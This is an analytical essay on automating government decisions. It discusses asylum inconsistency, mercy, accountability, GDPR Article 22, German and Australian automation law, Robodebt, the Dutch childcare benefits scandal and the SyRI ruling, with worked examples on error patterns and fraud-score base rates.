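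Leaving room for judgement also leads to unequal treatment. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) compared decisions by American asylum officers and immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%. Courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

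These figures seriously weaken any claim that a human decision is fairer simply because a human made it, but they do not show which Miami judge was right. A model trained on the court's past decisions would treat like cases alike, but only by blending the habits of the two judges. Governments can also make human judges more consistent, for example by giving them shared guidance and publishing grant rates. The evidence gives more support for automating the parts of an asylum case that have a definite answer, such as the date of the application, than for automating the judgement about danger.

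### Mercy

Mercy means sparing someone to whom a rule rightly applies. Suppose a tenant hid income and owes the housing office money, but has since become seriously ill. She has no claim in justice to keep the money, yet an official might decide not to pursue her. On one view, mercy has to be a gift, so if a program forgave the debts of every seriously ill tenant, forgiveness would become an entitlement, even if the program reviewed each tenant's file carefully.

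The tenant might well prefer the entitlement. Discretionary mercy tends to favour people who plead well or who resemble the official. A Dutch police officer who let a speeding driver off with a warning was showing mercy, but other drivers had no way to know why they did not receive it. Public officials who show mercy are also forgiving debts owed to everyone rather than to themselves.

Governments already forgive some debts by rule. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a waiver for debts that cost too much to recover, with a threshold that rises from $200 to $500. Because the waiver is meant to save money, a computer could easily apply it. Mercy justifies a narrower role for people, in which an official can waive a penalty or debt for reasons nobody listed in advance and must record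 those reasons.

### Someone who answers for the decision

Another argument is that if a decision ruins someone's life, a person should be able to explain it and bear the consequences if it was indefensible. A program cannot lose its job or stand trial. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the process.

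Responsibility does not always require a human decision in each case. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions that they never see. Australia's disability legislation treats whatever a computer does under it as the act of the agency's chief executive. But the agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, so the chief executive can answer for the system and its rules but cannot say why a particular claim failed unless somebody investigates.

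Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" examined the result. This supports having a responsible person available, though here that person reviewed the machine's result afterwards and did not replace the machine. Later review may be soon enough to correct a wrongly refused payment, but it is too late for someone the state has already deported.

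### A thousand officials and one system

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit in a year, and all of them are entitled to it. In one country, 1,000 officials decide 100 claims each. Each official wrongly refuses 5% of their claims, and the officials' mistakes are independent of each other. In another country, one program decides every claim. It always miscounts the income of people who are paid weekly, who make up 5% of applicants, but makes no other mistakes.

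Both countries wrongly refuse about 5,000 people. The officials' total would hardly vary, because independent slips average out. Its standard deviation is the square root of 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 69, so in most years it would fall between 4,860 and 5,140. The two sets of errors nevertheless have very different consequences:

| | 1,000 officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | About 5,000 | 5,000 |
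| Who they are | A random mix of applicants | Everyone paid weekly |
| Still refused after a second decision by another official or the same program | About 250 | 5,000 |
| Still refused after the agency traces one error to its cause and repairs it | About 4,999 | None, if it reruns the old cases |

When officials make mistakes independently, a second opinion is a powerful remedy, since only 5% of the 5,000 would suffer another mistake, whereas asking the same program again achieves nothing. But once the agency understands why the program refused one weekly-paid applicant, it can help all the others. Caputo makes the same point about court rulings that require an agency to improve an algorithm.

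The better choice therefore depends on how soon somebody finds the fault. If the agency repairs the program after a month, it will have wrongly refused about 420 people. If the repair takes three years, the total reaches 15,000, the same as with the officials, but the program will have refused the same weekly-paid workers year after year. Real officials are not fully independent of one another, because they share manuals and prejudices, as the Dutch grant officials did, so an actual office would fall somewhere between the two countries.

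A repair also helps only when the state can still make good the loss. An agency can send back pay with interest, but it cannot easily return a child's lost years with a parent. This is a reason to involve a person before any irreversible step, but a weaker reason to give that person sole control. If the program wrongly deported 1% of the people entitled to stay and officials wrongly deported 5%, banning the program would mean four more wrongful deportations for every hundred people entitled to stay. The state could instead require the program and an official to agree before it deports anyone. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.05% of these cases, though more people without a right to stay would then remain.

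### Where legislatures have drawn the line

France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed human behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The law also restricted administrative and private decisions based only on a computer profile of someone's personality. The French rule follows the argument from dignity because it singles out judgements on conduct.

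The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead goes by the effect on the person. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities read this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Having a reviewer approve every score does not exempt a decision from the article, because the human involvement must be meaningful.

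In its *SCHUFA* ruling of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the housing vendor's fraud score might fall under Article 22 even if an official signed each suspension.

For public agencies, the most important exception is for decisions authorised by law. A national parliament can use it to permit automated decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore mostly requires the state to get legal authority before automating a decision, and reserves few decisions for people if the legislature wants to automate them. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

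In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Its text would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Neither change would greatly affect a benefits office, which relies on legislation, not contracts. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text.

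Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have permitted significant automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards and to tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. An agency that wants to automate refusals of housing benefit no longer has to fit them within one of three exceptions. It would face the tighter limits with a disability benefit, because those decisions depend on medical evidence.

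Germany limits full automation according to the kind of judgement a decision requires. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts. The rule does not cover tax and social benefits, which have their own provisions. A social benefits decision can be fully automated if there is no reason for an official to handle the particular case.

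Section 35a fits the argument from equity well, but it protects human judgement only where the law already provides for it. A legislature can still replace discretion with fixed amounts, as the Dutch parliament did for student grants in 1986, and automation then becomes lawful because the decision no longer requires judgement.

### Australia's evaluative determinations

Australia has gone further than Germany. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that Australia's NDIS bill passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the lower house the next day, and received royal assent on 20 August. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the resulting *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. The changes the department listed for the Senate's final debate did not alter the automation provisions.

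The law allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. Brennan and her co-authors know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this.

Before a computer can make such a determination, the chief executive must publish an instrument listing circumstances that always lead to a particular result, such as a yes or a no. A program must be able to establish objectively whether these circumstances exist. A person decides all other cases. In the department's example, the program approves a claim for cheap equipment if the item is on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan.

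The department says that truly discretionary matters remain with people. This is right in the sense that the program only matches facts to a list, but the chief executive has already exercised the discretion for everyone, before any case arose. Aristotle's hard case fits the words of the rule, so the list will not identify it as one for a person to decide. Suppose the instrument says that the program always rejects late claims, and a woman misses the deadline because she is in a coma. Her claim is late, so the program would refuse it without sending it to anyone.

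In practice, Australia differs from Germany mainly in who may turn a judgement into a rule. Under Germany's section 35a, the legislature has to remove the discretion from the law. In Australia, the head of the agency can do it through an instrument that senators may read but cannot reject. Parliament listed four provisions for automation, mostly concerning claims and payments. The minister can add others if satisfied that this is "appropriate", though Parliament can disallow the additions. The government is considering adding the age and residence requirements for joining the scheme, and has left open how far computers will help plan people's support. Brennan and colleagues point out that, in theory, the minister's power could lead to the whole scheme being automated.

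They would generally ban the automation of evaluative judgements except where it clearly benefits the person concerned. They noted in May that every example in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. A rule that lets software approve claims but leaves refusals to people is appealing because a wrongly refused person bears most of the harm. The rule could not cover every refusal in an agency with 660,000 claims a day, many of which may fail over a missing form. It is much more workable for refusals that depend on judging a person's needs.

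### Caputo's three types as a sorting rule

Caputo sorts administrative action into three types and gives AI a different role in each:

| Type | Examples | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume cases with little discretion | Benefits, licences, permits | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases, explain results |
| Technical rulemaking | Air-quality standards, drug approvals | Summarise evidence and make expert judgement easier to check |
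| Value-laden trade-offs | Privacy against security, emissions against production | Set out the options and who gains or loses, without deciding |

The third row is based on the argument for democratic authorisation, which holds no matter how capable the software becomes. Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a system presents somebody's moral choice as a neutral calculation.

However, the scheme is too coarse for sorting decisions about individuals. Nearly all of them fall into the first type, including some that people have strong reasons to want a human to make. One of Caputo's own examples is whether a medical condition meets the statutory definition of disability, which doctors and tribunals can disagree about even when the definition is precise. The scheme also does not separate decisions by the consequences of an error, so a parking permit and a disability pension fall into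 the same group.

Value-laden choices also occur inside routine cases. The housing office handles thousands of similar claims, which places it in the first type, yet its cut-off weighs fraud against harm to honest tenants. Caputo's types work better if an agency applies them to each question within a decision, and then asks whether the answer condemns someone's conduct, whether an exception might be needed and whether the state could undo the harm. For the housing office, the result might look like this:

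| Question | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much rent support is due? | Program | Parliament has fixed the formula, and the office can repay any error |
| Is the tenant's lodger really her partner? | Program may accept her account, official decides against her | The answer depends on judging a relationship |
| Should payments stop because of suspected fraud? | Official | The step is close to an accusation and could cost her her home |
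| Should the office forgive an overpayment because of illness? | Official | Nobody can list every good reason in advance |
| Where should the fraud cut-off be? | A named official, within limits set by parliament | The choice trades one public value against another |

Keeping decisions with people costs money. If an official spends half an hour on each of the 500 claims that the low cut-off flags, the work takes 250 hours. Checking all 10,000 claims this way would take 5,000 hours, and officials would spend most of that time on sums that the program already gets right.

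## Turning a statute into a working system

The housing office can leave the rent calculation to a program because parliament has fixed the formula. Programmers still have to turn the formula into instructions, and even a precise statute leaves them choices. Suppose the statute reduces a tenant's monthly payment by 40 cents for each dollar of household income above $1,500 that month. A programmer could quickly code this rule in several ways that would pay the same tenant different amounts.

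### From legal text to code

Somebody first has to interpret the words. Income "in that month" could mean pay for work done in June or pay that arrives in June, and the cleaner's employer pays in arrears. "Household" might or might not include a son who is away at college. A lawyer would look at the statute's purpose and at earlier cases, but a programmer who doesn't notice the ambiguity will settle it unknowingly. Citron (2008) adds in *Technological Due Process* that programmers may favour yes-or-no questions because they are easy to code. For example, one American rule limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code only the three-month limit.

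The team then chooses which data will represent each legal term. The formula uses monthly income, but the office may hold only an annual figure from the tax authority. Menus on a form can also change who qualifies. In 2005 Florida's online benefits application required applicants to choose their status from a list that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law allowed these relatives to apply, but they could do so only through the online form, and staff could not overrule it.

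The program also needs a threshold for which discrepancies to query. If it queries every difference of a dollar between a tenant's figure and her employer's, thousands of people will get letters about rounding, but if it ignores differences below $500, some false claims will get through. For models that learn from data, *Procurement as Policy* argues that developers also make policy when they choose what the model optimises, what outcome it predicts and what kind of model to use. For example, a "fraud" model trained on every past overpayment would also flag people who make honest mistakes.

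The program also needs an instruction for missing facts. If the cleaner does not send her June payslip, the program could use May's figure, assume she earned nothing, stop her payment or pass the file to an official. Parliament may never have considered which it should do, but the choice determines who bears the cost when a letter is lost.

Finally, the team tests the program. Lawyers should use the statute itself to work out the right answers to a set of test cases, because testers who check the program only against its specification will miss any mistake in the specification. Colorado piloted its benefits system, which had more than 900 wrong rules, for only 20 days in a few counties before using it across the state. Citron reports that officials later published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and that caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the errors. In a 2007 audit, Texas's system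 got four of six food stamp test cases wrong.

### What Robodebt did

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at nearly every one of these steps. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran in various forms for about four years. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services.

The department had compared people's declared earnings with tax records for years. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings (2023)*, officials used to select about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment looked most likely. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years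 with as little work by its own staff as possible. The government expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process, which in outline worked like this:

1. Take the person's income for the year from the tax office.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of the year. (Often the system used the period of employment that the employer had given, if that was shorter.)
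3. Compare the average with the income the person declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference.
5. If they do not, treat the average as their real income and demand repayment.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on the income a person actually had in each fortnight. Parliament wanted people to get help when they were short of money, even if they had earned well earlier in the year.

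Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no income. His income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
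|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$50 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although he owes nothing. Averaging understates his income in the first half of the year and overstates it by the same amount in the second, but he claimed benefit only in the second half, so the errors do not cancel out.

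A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from Centrelink would have the same A$26,000 on his tax record, so the annual figure is a reason to ask a question but does not prove a debt. Many honest recipients were in the first man's position. A report for the Royal Commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, mentions people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

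### How the burden of proof moved

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from officials to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes for pay they had received five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since closed. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

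If someone did not reply, the system averaged their income, as the department had instructed for missing facts. The department knew how often this would happen, because only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots. Former recipients had often moved house or stopped checking their government account. People who did log on could also end up with a false debt. The website asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period shown. Many did because the total was right, but they had no warning that Centrelink would then spread it evenly across the period. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

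In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. It had not properly evaluated the trial or tested the screens with users. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these ordinary bugs would not have removed the false debts caused by averaging, because officials had asked for the software to average income.

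Published totals for Robodebt differ. In its class action ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, of whom some 381,000 had repaid about A$751 million. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, uses the Royal Commission's figures to count 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, including a further settlement approved in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

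### How the scheme ended

In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet submission was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about federal agencies, during a 2017 investigation. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the scheme continued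 until late 2019.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker, then brought a test case. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink claimed that she owed A$2,754. It sent eight letters to an address she had left and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87 before she knew about the debt. After she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her actual earnings from her former employer and her bank, which it could have done before demanding any money. It found that she owed A$1.48.

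The government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, so the court made its orders by consent. The judge wrote that the decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that she earned the same amount each fortnight, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported.

The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, once the false debts were in the news. The report made 57 recommendations, including that cabinet proposals should state whether they need new legislation and attach any legal advice on the point, and that departments should consult welfare groups and frontline staff. It also recommended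 that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms government uses to automate decisions. Many of the recommendations concern how officials handle legal advice and answer investigators, which fits the scheme's history, since lawyers knew of its central fault before anyone built it.

### Citron's argument that programmers make law

Danielle Citron described the general problem seven years before the Robodebt pilots. She starts from a distinction in American administrative law. An agency must give a person notice and a hearing when it decides that person's case, but when it makes a rule for many people, it usually publishes a draft and invites comments because it cannot hear everyone individually. The Supreme Court drew this line in two tax cases. In 1908 it upheld the right to a hearing for people whom Denver had taxed based on their individual circumstances, and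 in 1915 it found no such right where a tax applied to everyone.

An automated benefits system both makes rules and decides individual cases, and Citron argues that it follows the procedures for neither. A programmer who leaves out an exception changes the rule for everyone the exception covered. The agency treats this as technical work, so it doesn't publish a draft, and voters, ministers and courts cannot see that the rule has changed. Programmers also lack the legal authority to make policy and the expertise that might excuse their doing so.

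Hearings are a poor way to find such mistakes. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to trace a fault in the code, and the claimant stands to gain $600. The expense looks unjustified in that one case, even if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $600 each, or $3 million in all. Citron therefore wants quality control of the system itself, to find some of the faults that claimants' challenges can no longer expose. She calls her approach "technological due process".

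Citron's evidence comes from systems that failed. It shows that programmers can change the law by accident, but not how often they do so or whether caseworkers did so less often. She acknowledges that junior officials also make policy, as Lipsky argued, and that a new system might automate their habits.

Robodebt fits her account only in part, because averaging incomes was a choice by officials rather than a programmer's mistake. Her point about procedure applies more strongly to that choice, because officials could leave averaging out of a cabinet paper but could hardly have left it out of a draft rule explaining how Centrelink would calculate debts.

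### Whether to treat code as a regulation

It seems odd that a contractor can change a benefit rule by editing a file if a minister could not do so without publishing a regulation. Tech Policy Press' *When government algorithms quietly become rules* calls such design choices "invisible policymaking" and argues that some may need to go through formal rulemaking. American agencies can reply that their code only interprets the law, since the duty to invite comments does not cover interpretive rules.

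Consultation also has drawbacks. Critics of American rulemaking have long complained that it is so slow and expensive that agencies find other ways to make policy. A duty to consult on every line of code would encourage this. It would also delay fixes. A cancer patient in Colorado who was wrongly denied Medicaid might have had to wait for a comment period to close before programmers could restore her coverage.

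A workable test is whether changing a setting could change what a person receives or has to prove while the statute stayed the same. The housing office's choice between pay earned and pay received meets this test, and so does its treatment of a missing payslip. The office should publish these choices as rules and consult on them. If code departs from a published rule, the office could correct it straight away and announce the correction afterwards. Models that change as they learn make it harder to tell when a rule has changed.

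Few people can read code, so the office should also publish the rules in plain language, with worked cases. A welfare lawyer would have seen the problem with Robodebt from the rule "if you do not reply, we divide your annual income by 26". The office can keep exact fraud indicators secret, but it must publish the method for calculating what somebody owes.

### What parliaments have authorised

Legislatures have generally dealt with automation through short, general clauses. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, identified 35 Australian federal Acts that let computers make decisions, in fields from patents to migration. They read the parliamentary debates and supporting documents and found that most of the clauses had passed with little or no debate. Many were small parts of large bills that amended several laws at once. A desktop review in the Attorney-General's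 Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 laws with such provisions.

The clauses usually let the head of a department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treat those decisions as that person's own, as in the disability scheme. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which dates from 2001, covers "any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions". The bill's explanatory memorandum described a modest use, in which a program would deduct existing debts from people's benefit payments. Jobberns and Guihot point out that the section's wording extends much further and does not exclude discretionary decisions.

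Section 6A could not have made Robodebt lawful. It let a program do what the secretary had the power to do, and the secretary had no power to raise a debt from averaged income. An agency that cites such a clause has shown that it may use a computer, but it still needs a legal basis for each rule the computer applies.

The lack of debate is less serious because Senate committees also scrutinise bills. The Attorney-General's Department says these committees often rely on a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The council had recommended that computers make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. Senators would have learned little from a longer debate on section 6A, because the section does not specify what any particular program will do. They would have learned more if the department had been required to lay the program's rules before Parliament.

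### Three remedies

Lawyers and programmers could draft the statute and the code together. A programmer who has to specify what happens when a claimant does not reply will raise the question while the legislature can still answer it. Finding qualified people is difficult, however. Molina-Jimenez and Felizia, in *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility*, assume teams who understand computing, policymaking, law and human rights. Citron expects that even people who combine computing with policy knowledge would be scarce and expensive. Joint drafting also comes too late for existing statutes, and it depends on officials being honest about what they plan to build.

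Publishing the code and its rules works for old systems too, and it does not require officials to recognise their own mistakes. But someone with power has to act on what outsiders find. In December 2016, three months after the full launch of Robodebt, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister explaining why averaging produced false debts. Ministers defended the scheme, which ran for almost three more years.

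Molina-Jimenez and Felizia propose a third approach. They use "smart contract" for code that puts legal obligations into effect, either by enforcing them or only by monitoring them. An enforcing program would collect an overdue payment automatically, while a monitoring program would record the late payment and leave the response to whoever examined the record. Their hybrid version enforces obligations in ordinary cases but stops and calls in a person or committee when a case needs human judgement. They would enforce automatically only where prevention is strictly necessary.

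Their paper is a design proposal, but Centrelink's earlier practice was close to it. The computer found a discrepancy, and an officer then worked out what it meant. This limits the harm even when the rule in the program is wrong, since a false match leads to a question instead of a debt. But it is slow. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies that Robodebt was to process. The Royal Commission thought officers had probably already recovered most of the money through the files they had reviewed, so checking the rest would have recovered much less per hour of work.

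An agency with limited money should probably start by publishing its rules, which is cheap, and reserve monitoring for steps that take money away from people. Joint drafting is most useful when a legislature is creating a new benefit.

### Rules that are easy to code

This attention to code could make the law itself worse. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a limit of three months, from standards, such as "hardship", which somebody has to judge. Citron fears that agencies will choose policies made of simple questions even when there are strong reasons for more nuanced ones. She cites an account of IT specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Joint drafting could increase this pressure by giving programmers a say while the law is still being written.

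Simpler rules can still be better. The Administrative Review Council found that complex and frequently amended legislation makes errors likely, especially where staff turnover is high and training is limited. Claimants can also check a fixed limit themselves, just as they can check the rent formula. Language models weaken the technical reason for avoiding standards, but not the reasons for having an official apply them.

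A legislature can also keep a standard inside an automated system. Florida limited how long people could receive cash assistance but allowed extensions for hardship. An eligibility worker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship and entered the decision, and the program handled the rest of the case. This arrangement lasts only as long as the agency will pay for the interview. Robodebt's projected savings depended on keeping compliance officers out of most cases.

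## What the state may presume about citizens and ask of them

Officials who run a benefits system must decide what to assume when they do not know whether a claimant has told the truth. Under Robodebt, officials presumed a debt and left recipients to disprove it. They could instead have treated each claim as honest until they found evidence against it. This choice matters more once software can screen everybody, because the state can then act on a suspicion with almost no effort.

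### What each side owes

A social contract gives citizens duties too. A tenant on housing benefit lives partly on other people's taxes, and she may be the only one who knows what she earned last month or who shares her flat. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow shared rules owe it to them to follow those rules too. On this view, the tenant has a duty to give the benefits office true information, give reasonable help in checking it, and repay any money she was not entitled to.

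The same argument limits what she owes. She cannot have a duty to send a payslip that her employer never issued, or to answer a letter that never reached her. If the state wants her to cooperate, it has to give her a usable way to do so and allow for some mistakes. It must also presume that she is honest.

The presumption that a claimant is honest is better based on her standing as a free and equal citizen than on the fact that most claimants are honest. If it rested on that fact, officials could drop it for any group with a higher rate of fraud, including the group's honest members. Her standing as a citizen means the state may treat her as a cheat only because of something she has done. The state may still check claims, just as a ticket inspector may ask every passenger for a ticket without accusing anyone. But it may not withhold a tenant's rent money because she resembles people who cheated.

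### How a risk score selects people

A fraud score gives weight to features that were more common among past false claims, such as frequent changes of address, and the software flags claims above a cut-off for an investigator. How often a flag is right depends on how common fraud is, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a model flags 80% of the frauds and 5% of the honest claimants:

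| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 flagged people, 800, or 14%, have committed fraud. The rest are honest. The model correctly clears 95% of honest claimants, but they outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so most of the people it flags are honest. In general, if *p* is the share of claimants who commit fraud, *d* the share of fraudulent claimants the model flags and *f* the share of honest claimants it flags, then the chance that a flagged person has committed fraud is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With a fraud rate of 10%, 64% of the people the same model flagged would have committed fraud. With a rate of 1%, the model would have to flag fewer than 0.81% of honest claimants for a flagged person to be more likely than not to have committed fraud.

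### What the state may ask of a flagged person

A 14% chance of fraud is a good reason to review a claim but a poor reason to suspend payment. Suppose each claimant receives €100 a week and the agency suspends everyone the model flags for six weeks. It would withhold €2.97 million from honest people and €480,000 from fraudsters. If the agency kept paying while it investigated, it would risk at most €480,000, some of which it could later recover.

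The state should therefore base what it asks of someone on what it knows about her in particular. It can start with records it already holds, which requires nothing from her. If these do not match her claim, an official can ask a specific question, such as whether a second employer paid her in June, and keep paying her while she answers. The state should demand her bank statements or visit her home only if a particular fact casts doubt on the claim.

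Whoever claims money should normally have to prove that they are owed it. An applicant is asking the state for something and knows her own circumstances, so it is fair to expect her to show that she qualifies. Likewise, when the state demands repayment, it should have to show that it overpaid.

Someone hiding cash wages has a reason to stay silent, and if silence had no consequences, the duty to cooperate would mean little. The agency could reasonably stop future payments once it knows that she received the question, was able to answer and chose not to. But her silence would not show that she owed money for earlier years.

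### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefits, disregarded most of these limits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" the authorities adopted in 2013. Developers built it by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. It scored each application on several dozen risk factors, and its self-learning part could change the scoring without new instructions from a programmer.

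The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who was not told why the score was high. They suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. They then asked for more evidence of entitlement, but consistently refused to say what was missing or wrong.

One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor, presumably because the model did not distinguish one foreign nationality from another. This defence is weak because a foreign parent still got a higher risk score than a Dutch parent with an identical application. The authorities had a legitimate reason to check whether parents were living in the country legally, because the benefit depended on it, but that is a different question from whether foreigners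 fill in forms less accurately. Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The rules on repayment then turned small errors into large debts. The state covered up to 96% of a poor family's childcare costs, and the family paid the rest. If the costs were €10,000 and the family paid only €300 of its €400 share, the authorities could demand the entire €9,600 back. A missing signature could have the same result. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

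The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of parents wrongly accused at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Some families lost their homes or their jobs, and some parents divorced. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only part of the cause. If officials had selected files at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though different ones. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), adds that the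 authorities considered people with the highest benefits most likely to commit fraud. Because the poorest families qualified for the highest benefits, this assumption singled them out for being poor.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had already considered another fraud system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), which let a minister combine records from tax, benefits, immigration and municipal bodies to find people worth investigating. It drew on 17 categories of data. Each suspicious feature earned points, and a total above a secret cut-off could lead to a "risk report" on the person. The legislative papers gave the example of somebody with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who had registered several vehicles in a short time.

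The Hague District Court (2020) held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, which by the state's uncontested figures cost hundreds of millions of euros, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life.

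The court ruled against SyRI mainly because of its secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model even to the court, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to it, so the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI used only a "simple decision tree". They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, because the state did not have to tell them that one existed. The state could keep the report for up to two years and share it with the police or prosecutors on request. SyRI had been used only in "problem" districts, and nobody could tell without seeing the model whether it linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background.

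The amount of data was another reason. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. Each participating agency decided whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the whole project beforehand.

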